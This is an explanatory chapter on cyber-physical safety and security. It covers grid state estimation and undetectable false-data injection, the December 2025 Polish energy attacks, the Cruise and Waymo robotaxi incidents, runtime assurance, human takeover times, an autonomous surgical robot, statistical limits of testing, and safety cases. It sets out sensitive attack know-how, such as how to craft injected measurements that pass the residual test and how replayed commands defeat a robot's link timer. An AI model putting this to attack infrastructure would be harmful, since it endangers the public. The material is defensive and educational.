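Grid operators used a form of physics-based detection long before anyone gave it that name. A control centre has more measurements than it strictly needs, so software can look for the state of the grid that best fits all of them. In a simplified form,

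z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the unknown state (mainly the voltage angles at the substations), and e is measurement error. The matrix H describes how each measurement would depend on the state if the meters were perfect, which follows from the layout of the grid. The software calculates the best estimate, x̂, and then the residual

r = z − Hx̂

If the residual is too large, the software assumes that some measurement is bad and looks for it.

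Suppose one line carries 300 MW into a substation and two others carry out 100 and 200 MW, with losses small enough to ignore. If a fault makes the first meter read 360, the numbers no longer add up. The best-fitting estimate differs from each reading by 20 MW, and the software detects the error. But if an attacker raises the first reading to 360 and the second to 160, the numbers still add up, and the software accepts the false readings.

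In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this works for a grid of any size. Let a be the false values that the attacker adds to the measurements. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the best estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before, so the test can't detect the change, however low the threshold is. The test was designed for faulty meters, whose readings wouldn't be expected to agree with one another.

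The attacker must know enough about the grid to calculate a consistent set of values and be able to change several measurements at once. Liu, Ning and Reiter also used the simplified linear equations above, whereas real grids are nonlinear, but Cardenas notes that later experiments confirmed the attack on software used by the energy industry. A false estimate may lead operators to reroute power to relieve a line that isn't overloaded, or to take no action on one that is overloaded, though it doesn't open a breaker by itself.

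One defence is to protect selected meters. In the substation example, protecting any two of the three is enough, because the two trusted readings determine what the third should be. György Dán and Henrik Sandberg worked out which meters to protect first when a utility can't afford to secure them all. Oliver Kosut and colleagues designed a more sensitive detector. Operators can also make a small, deliberate change to the grid and check that the measurements change as expected. An attacker using an outdated H would get the new measurements wrong. Cardenas doubts that this is always practical, since it disturbs a working system to check for an unlikely attack.

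### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attackers who struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, used much blunter methods. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the devices that carry measurements and commands between each site's substation and the grid operator. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating power. In two cases, they also disabled protective relays, which could have made an electrical fault more dangerous. CERT Polska believes the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised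 the grid that day. At the large heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to erase the computers' data.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, suffered the clearest physical effect. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. The intruders had halted the controllers and locked the staff out of them. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

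Maintenance was under way at the time, so the staff assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. By then the repairs had erased the controllers' logs. Safety and security conflicted here, because restoring the heat supply quickly also destroyed evidence. The intruders were still in the plant's network when the repairs began.

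The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network linking a grid operator to its customers' equipment. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route. Outsiders couldn't reach the network from the internet, but devices inside it could contact one another. Similar arrangements are common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

Investigators have disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The malware had some resemblance to the tools of a different group, Sandworm, but not enough for CERT Polska to attribute the attack to Sandworm. The security company ESET had attributed the malware to Sandworm with medium confidence. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that in July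 2026 the British government and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). This fits CERT Polska's finding better than ESET's, because Western governments link Static Tundra to the FSB and Sandworm to Russian military intelligence.

### Why confirmed injuries are few

None of the attacks described above is publicly known to have injured anyone. But in 2008, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź switched tram points by remote control, derailing four trams and injuring twelve people. Attacks on ordinary IT can also hurt people. King's College Hospital in London found that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death, although the attackers never accessed a medical device.

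There are many more published demonstrations than confirmed attacks. Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, usually on the researchers' own machine and with plenty of time, but not how often anyone will attempt it. Real attackers also run into protections designed for accidents. One study that Cardenas cites found it very difficult to black out a large grid by suddenly switching hundreds of thousands of household appliances, partly because automatic load shedding limits the damage. In Poland, the smaller plant's operators had backups and knew how to restart it.

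The low count is weak evidence that the danger is small, because some attacks are mistaken for faults and the evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it. Attackers' abilities are also changing. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of one of the data-erasing programs used on 29 December. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant spent about a week exploring its network before stopping the turbine, and AI tools could shorten such preparation.

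## Safe states and handing over to people

Engineers try to give a machine a safe state that it can enter after a fault or an attack upsets a control loop. In this state, the risk of harm is acceptably low. A fail-safe system enters it automatically. In a lorry, air pressure holds strong springs away from the brakes, so if a hose bursts, the springs apply the brakes. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. Airliners need fail-operational flight controls because an aircraft has no safe state in mid-air.

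In both designs, the system has to detect a fault and respond before the fault can cause a hazardous event. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls the time between the fault and that event the "fault-tolerant time interval."

### Where each machine can stop

A car can usually stop, but a stopped car that endangers hardly anyone at the kerb could cause a serious crash in a motorway lane at night or on a level crossing. A driverless car therefore needs steering, brakes and sensors that keep working after a fault for long enough to reach a safer place, perhaps half a minute. It has to be fail-operational for that time and can be fail-safe afterwards.

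SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines terms for automated driving, calls the end point a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the name because the standard only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Companies can also keep their cars off roads the cars handle badly by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions an automated system is designed to work in. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, paused motorway trips nationwide in November 2026. Repeated incidents in construction zones had led California's regulators to intervene.

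A surgical robot can respond to a fault by freezing. Many robot arms have joint brakes that lock when the power fails, so the arm doesn't drop. But a frozen instrument may be gripping an artery while the patient keeps breathing and may be bleeding, so freezing is safe only for as long as the patient can wait. After that, someone at the bedside has to release the instrument, take it out and finish the operation by hand. The surgeon can't do this from a remote console, so even remote surgery requires a trained team and the right instruments in the room with the patient.

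A power grid cannot pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment, and shutting it down is itself an accident for the people who depend on it. Operators therefore run the network so that it can lose any single large line or generator and keep working, which makes it fail-operational for one fault at a time. After a bigger loss, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. A complete blackout protects the machinery, but recovery takes hours, partly because most power stations need electricity to start.

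Individual parts of the grid do have safe states, but entering them can endanger the grid as a whole, as happened when power plants disconnected to protect themselves during the Iberian blackout.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a safer place to stop. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, which combined a law firm's report with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from the two parts:

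| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, and the taxi, at about 9 km/h, kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hit her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software stopped tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commanded braking and steering |
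| 0 | The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel made the software switch to a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

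Exponent concluded that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Few people could have done that, because most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond even to an easily recognised hazard directly ahead, and she was in the lane for about half that time. But a driver who had just seen the Nissan hit her might have braked earlier. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

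Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to either keep the car where it was after a collision or move it out of the traffic lane, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so it was assuming that it had hit one. The car still moved off because the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

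The taxi thus selected its safe state using the same perception that had just failed. Cruise had defined five degraded states, each with its own response, from a minor defect that could wait until the evening to a total loss of automated driving. When the trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin, a cruder safeguard detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded and slowed it to a stop, although the software never identified the cause. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

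After stopping, the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should stay still after a collision until a remote assistant has looked at the scene, even if it blocks traffic, and suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to prefer moving. Koopman warns that the investigation report is partly redacted and probably presents Cruise as favorably as possible.

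Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated version would have stayed stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The accident is therefore some evidence that the optimistic end of the range was wrong.

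### San Francisco without traffic lights

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city caused trouble by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns, and they passed more than 7,000 of these lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car that was unsure would ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and would wait in place until someone answered. This had worked in smaller outages. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 p.m. it received far more requests than usual and took longer to answer them. The company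 suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says not all of these were at dark signals and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles.

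As well as causing traffic jams, the cars obstructed the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed on behalf of the emergency services as well, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded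 at a hearing in March that "we did not perform well".

Such a service can quickly fall behind. Suppose that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute between them. At 35 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are queuing and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for its fleet. A company that staffs for an average day relies on its cars needing help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once, much as one shared password can disable two supposedly independent safety channels.

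The fallback also depended on infrastructure that the outage could damage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection can't receive an answer from a remote assistant, however many are on duty. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult for a remote service that deals with each car separately.

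Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer requests. This is probably a better remedy than hiring more assistants, because it prevents most of the requests. It wouldn't help much after an earthquake, when the cars might need help for many different reasons. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

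Koopman's advice to wait after a collision still makes sense despite the outage. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and happen one at a time, so a remote assistant will nearly always be free, and blocking the road for a minute is minor compared with the injury it could prevent. During a power cut, however, dark signals are common and hundreds of cars meet them at once. Designers therefore have to judge a safe state by what happens when the whole fleet enters it.

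### A simple controller in reserve

Cruise's software used complicated perception to choose its fallback. Runtime assurance is a way of designing a fallback that depends on as little complicated software as possible. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a version called the Simplex architecture and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft normally used a new, sophisticated flight controller, but it could switch to a second one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

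A runtime assurance system has a complex controller, which may be a learned model that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly, and a monitor. In each cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the machine by the next cycle.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
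4. If not, the monitor switches to the simple controller.
5. Once the machine has regained a comfortable margin, the monitor may switch back.

The third step matters most. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe, so it isn't enough to check that the machine is safe now. With this design, engineers only have to prove the monitor, the switch and the simple controller correct. If the assumptions behind the proof hold, no error in the complex controller can cause a collision.

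To calculate the margin, engineers define a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a surgical robot, h could be the distance between an instrument and a region it must not enter. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it could be the distance left over after an emergency stop. Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s² and needs 0.5 seconds to react. It covers 10 m before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 6), or 33.3 m, while they do. It therefore needs about 43 m, and in general

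h = d − 0.5v − v²/12

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. A basic monitor would do nothing until h reached zero and then brake as hard as possible.

A control barrier function, a method that Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, gives a smoother result. The monitor permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. If the controller always uses the full allowance, the margin after t seconds is h(0)·e^(−αt), which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. At h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin may not shrink at all.

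In the braking example, if the car slows at b m/s², then

dh/dt = −v + b(0.5 + v/6)

Putting this into the condition gives the least braking that the monitor will accept. With α = 0.5 per second and the car still at 20 m/s:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 56.7 m | None |
| 83 m | 40 m | None, but the limit is reached |
| 70 m | 26.7 m | 1.7 m/s² |
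| 50 m | 6.7 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 0 m | 5.2 m/s² |

The brakes can deliver 6 m/s², so the car can always comply. In practice it would begin to slow gently at 83 m and would be travelling at less than 20 m/s by 50 m. A larger α delays the braking and makes it sharper. A smaller α makes the car brake earlier and more gently, which passengers may notice as slow driving.

### When the monitor is wrong

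All of this depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model of the machine. If either is wrong, the car can hit an obstacle even though the monitor does exactly what its designers proved it would do. Suppose a faulty sensor overstates every distance by 10%. The basic monitor starts the emergency stop when the measured distance is 43.3 m, but the obstacle is really 39.4 m away, and the car hits it at about 25 km/h. If the sensor is accurate but the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h.

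If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can subtract the largest one from h and assume the worst plausible road surface. The car then brakes earlier, but the proof holds again. The error in a falsified measurement has no such limit. If an attacker removes an obstacle from the lidar data, the monitor calculates a large margin and never switches to the simple controller. A monitor that shares its sensors with the complex controller will fail along with it, so the monitor needs at least one sensor of its own, such as a separate radar. The attacker could also add a false obstacle to the data, making the monitor stop the car in fast traffic. Researchers similarly disabled the Raven II surgical robot by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop.

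The definition of h can also omit a hazard. For example, a monitor that measured only the clear road ahead of the bumper would not have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi.

Barrier functions are more useful against an intruder who controls commands but can't alter measurements. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider systems whose computers can recover from an attack within a guaranteed time, for example by restarting. They prove that the system stays safe if

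ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … ≤ c

where c is the margin that the system normally keeps, T is the time each part takes to recover, and ρ is the fastest rate at which a hijacked part could use up the margin. (They write ρ as a negative number.) Suppose that a car keeps 10 m in hand, that hijacked brakes could use up 24 m per second and that hijacked steering could use up 8 m per second. Recovery times of 0.25 and 0.5 seconds are then just short enough, because 6 m and 4 m add up to 10 m.

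The method works regardless of the order of the attacks or whether they overlap, so engineers don't have to check every combination. But it works only if each part is attacked at most once before the system has had time to rebuild its margin, and if the normal controllers have access to the system's true state. Badr and Al Maruf tested the method on the heating of connected rooms, where a controller has far more time to recover than in a car.

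### Levels of autonomy

In many designs the fallback is a person. SAE J3016 sorts automated driving into six levels, largely by what the system does and who takes over when it can't continue. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for medical robots.

| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives, perhaps with warnings or brief interventions | The surgeon controls every movement |
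| 1 | The system steers or controls the speed | The robot assists, for example by resisting movement into a forbidden area |
| 2 | The system does both while the driver supervises | The robot carries out a task, such as stitching, that the surgeon has started |
| 3 | The system drives in certain conditions, and a person takes over on request | The robot proposes plans, and carries out the one the surgeon approves |
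| 4 | The system drives in certain conditions and needs no person as a fallback | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a person could | The robot performs a whole operation without a person |

The same autonomy level can mean different things for cars and surgical robots. A level 4 taxi has nobody at the wheel, but a doctor still watches a level 4 surgical robot. A level 4 car can also stop by itself, whereas someone still has to finish an operation that stops halfway. In a 2024 review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared since 2015, Audrey Lee and colleagues placed 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3.

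Neither scale measures safety. A level 2 car may be more dangerous than a level 1 car because its driver must do all the supervision but has little else to do, while a level 1 car keeps the driver busy.

### How quickly people can take over

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent. At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 m in 2.7 seconds, which is further than the whole emergency stop in the braking example.

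Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Even after taking the wheel, drivers may need time to regain full control. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. These are mostly simulator results, and people may react differently in real danger, but no plausible difference would make a distracted driver a good fallback for a hazard two seconds away.

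The United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after prompting the driver to take over in a planned handover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself. It must also handle sudden emergencies, such as another car cutting in, without waiting for the driver. In effect, the system has to be fail-operational until the driver is ready.

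Supervising a system without an alarm is harder still, because the person has to notice the problem first. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. More reliable automation makes this worse, since the supervisor sees fewer problems and has less reason to expect one. The driver in Uber's Tempe crash was looking at a phone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do so, and that designers leave them the situations too difficult to automate. Surgeons could face the same problem if robots took over the routine parts of operations.

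A remote assistant also doesn't know what happened in the few seconds before connecting. Cruise's staff connected quickly, but the car was already moving and the video was slightly delayed. Remote assistance works well for questions that can wait, such as whether a road is closed. In more urgent situations, the car has to keep itself in a safe state until the answer arrives.

### A robot that removes gallbladders

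In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere reported that a robot called SRT-H had carried out part of a gallbladder removal without human control. They tested it on eight pig gallbladders, with the surrounding tissue, outside the animals' bodies. On each one, the robot completed 17 steps to place clips on the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder and cut between the clips.

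SRT-H learned from recordings of people performing the same steps. It has two models, the upper of which uses camera images to produce a short instruction in ordinary English, such as to grip the gallbladder or move the left arm to the right. The lower model turns the instruction and the images into movements. When a grip slipped or a clip applier missed, the upper model could issue a correction, and the robot would try again. This ability to recover is the most interesting result for safety, because a robot that can correct a small error has less need to stop and call for a surgeon.

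All eight attempts succeeded, but even a robot that fails in 31% of operations would have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment couldn't show what the robot would do if it cut a blood vessel in a living patient.

Runtime assurance would only partly solve this. A monitor could keep the instruments inside a permitted area, but one of the most serious errors in gallbladder surgery, clipping or cutting the wrong duct, can happen within that area. To prevent it, the monitor would have to recognise the ducts, the same difficult perception task that the robot's own models perform. For now, having a surgeon confirm the anatomy before the robot cuts is a more dependable check. The robot can hold still while it waits because nothing is bleeding yet.

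The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety*. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that the agency published draft guidance in September 2026 and planned a workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The workshop was scheduled for 2 and 3 December, and the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience to help it weigh benefits against risks (FDA, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026).

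Autonomous and remote surgery need the same fallback. If the autonomous robot's software fails or the remote surgeon's connection drops, someone beside the patient has to take over before the delay causes harm. A hospital that buys such a robot to manage with fewer surgeons may not have anyone in the room who can do this.

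## Showing that a system is safe and secure enough

The gallbladder robot succeeded in eight operations in a row, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of nearly a third. Testing any safety-critical system has the same statistical limitation, which becomes severe when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms,

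n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

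3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The random variation in a count of N deaths is about √N, so the company would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody can statistically measure the level of reliability required of software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The usual target is less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 computers running side by side.

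They also rejected the shortcut of having two teams write separate programs and calculating how often both would fail from each program's failure rate. If each program fails in one hour out of 30,000 and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But to check that the failures are independent, engineers would have to count the hours in which both programs fail, which takes as long as testing the pair directly.

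ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lets carmakers rely on the record of a part already in service. For the strictest grade, it requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, which gives only 70% confidence that the rate is no more than one per billion hours. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would take three years to accumulate those hours, so carmakers cannot use this route for a new part.

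All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, which is less safe to assume after a software update, and that future use resembles the tests, which is less safe to assume when the system moves to a new city. They are even less informative about attacks, since a million miles without an intrusion may only mean that nobody attempted one.

### Waymo's crash record

Companies can collect far more miles by carrying passengers than by test driving. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

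| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Three serious crashes is a small number, but if the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%, even allowing for chance.

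Data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The company estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both cars. Counting each collision once would nearly halve the human rate and make driverless cars look worse than they are.

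About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

Waymo is assessing itself, although it publishes the data for others to check, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which is peer-reviewed, applied the method to 56.7 million miles. A more serious criticism is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting, and many drivers have old cars. Waymo points to an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared its driverless cars with human-driven cars from the model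 years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, the driverless cars still had 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has good figures for the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, so a comparison with them isn't yet possible.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. It includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo, so a car that swerves to avoid one and hits a tree isn't counted. It also leaves out the 40-minute delay that a stalled Waymo caused an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. The figures combine all versions of the software, so they can't show whether the latest release is better or worse than the one before.

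These are real gaps, but the human figure would have to be more than five times too high to cancel an 82% reduction. The advantage is weakest in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Those totals don't separate cars that hit something from cars that were hit.

Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. The company has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the distance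 needed rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

For now, the evidence on deaths is indirect. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The steep fall in serious injuries also makes it unlikely that the cars cause as many deaths as human drivers, but the data can't yet rule it out.

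### The safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, because the version would have a crash record only after it was on the road. A safety case is a structured argument that starts with a claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix, and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or field data to support it. Engineers must also state the assumptions behind the argument. They often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and the links between them.

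A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. Some contradict a claim directly, as when a car hits something that, according to the case, it would avoid. Others undermine the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, as when engineers find that they tested the wrong version of the software.

A short example shows how the pieces fit. Take a surgical robot that receives commands over a network, and the claim that *if the link to the console fails, the instrument tip stops within 5 mm*. While commands are arriving, the robot follows them. A timer in the robot restarts with each valid command, and if it reaches 40 milliseconds, the robot stops the arm. The distance travelled is at most

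d = v (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a)

where v is the highest speed the robot allows, t₁ is the timer's limit, t₂ is the time the robot then takes to apply the brakes, and a is the deceleration. With v = 50 mm/s, t₁ = 40 ms, t₂ = 10 ms and a = 1,000 mm/s², the tip covers 2.5 mm before the brakes act and 1.25 mm while they do. The total of 3.75 mm leaves some margin. The formula turns the claim into four smaller ones:

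| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tip never exceeds 50 mm/s | A limit built into the motor drives, tested with every joint at full speed | Malware changes the commands after the check |
| The robot notices a lost link within 40 ms | Timing analysis, and tests in which someone unplugs the cable | The robot accepts messages that didn't come from the console |
| The brakes engage within another 10 ms | Measurements under the heaviest computing load | A flood of network traffic slows the processor |
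| The arm decelerates at 1,000 mm/s² or more | Bench tests with worn brakes and the heaviest instrument | The hospital attaches a heavier instrument |

The security assumption, in the second row, is that only the console can produce a valid command. The timer measures the time since the last valid command, so it can reliably detect a failed link only if this assumption holds. If an intruder cuts off the surgeon and replays recorded commands, the timer keeps restarting and the arm keeps moving. An engineer who considered only broken cables would have no reason to ask for evidence against this attack, but the evidence for this row has to include message authentication, a counter or time stamp that makes the robot reject old messages, and an account of who holds the keys.

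Otherwise the cause of the silence doesn't matter. The robot stops whether the cable has come loose or someone has flooded the network.

Malware inside the robot would weaken the safety argument more. In the 2016 experiments on the Raven II, malware altered the motor commands after the safety software had approved them. If such a change raised the speed to 200 mm/s, the tip would travel 30 mm after the link failed, even if the timer and brakes worked perfectly. The speed limit should therefore be enforced in the motor drives, where the main computer can't change it.

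Testing works well for a claim this narrow. The engineers could unplug the cable at random moments, once a minute, and finish 3,000 tests in 50 hours. If the tip stopped in time in every test, they could be 95% confident that it overshoots in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidental link failures. A single stop at 5.2 mm would disprove the claim as worded. However many times they unplugged the cable, though, the tests would provide no evidence about forged commands.

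The 40 ms limit is a compromise between false stops and stopping distance. On a busy network, gaps between messages may exceed the limit several times an hour, and each such gap would freeze the arm in the middle of an operation. Raising the limit to 100 ms would reduce false stops but increase the stopping distance to 6.75 mm, unless the designers also lowered the top speed to about 38 mm/s. The claim covers only the first moments. Whether a frozen instrument is safe for the next ten minutes depends on the team at the bedside, so that period needs a separate claim.

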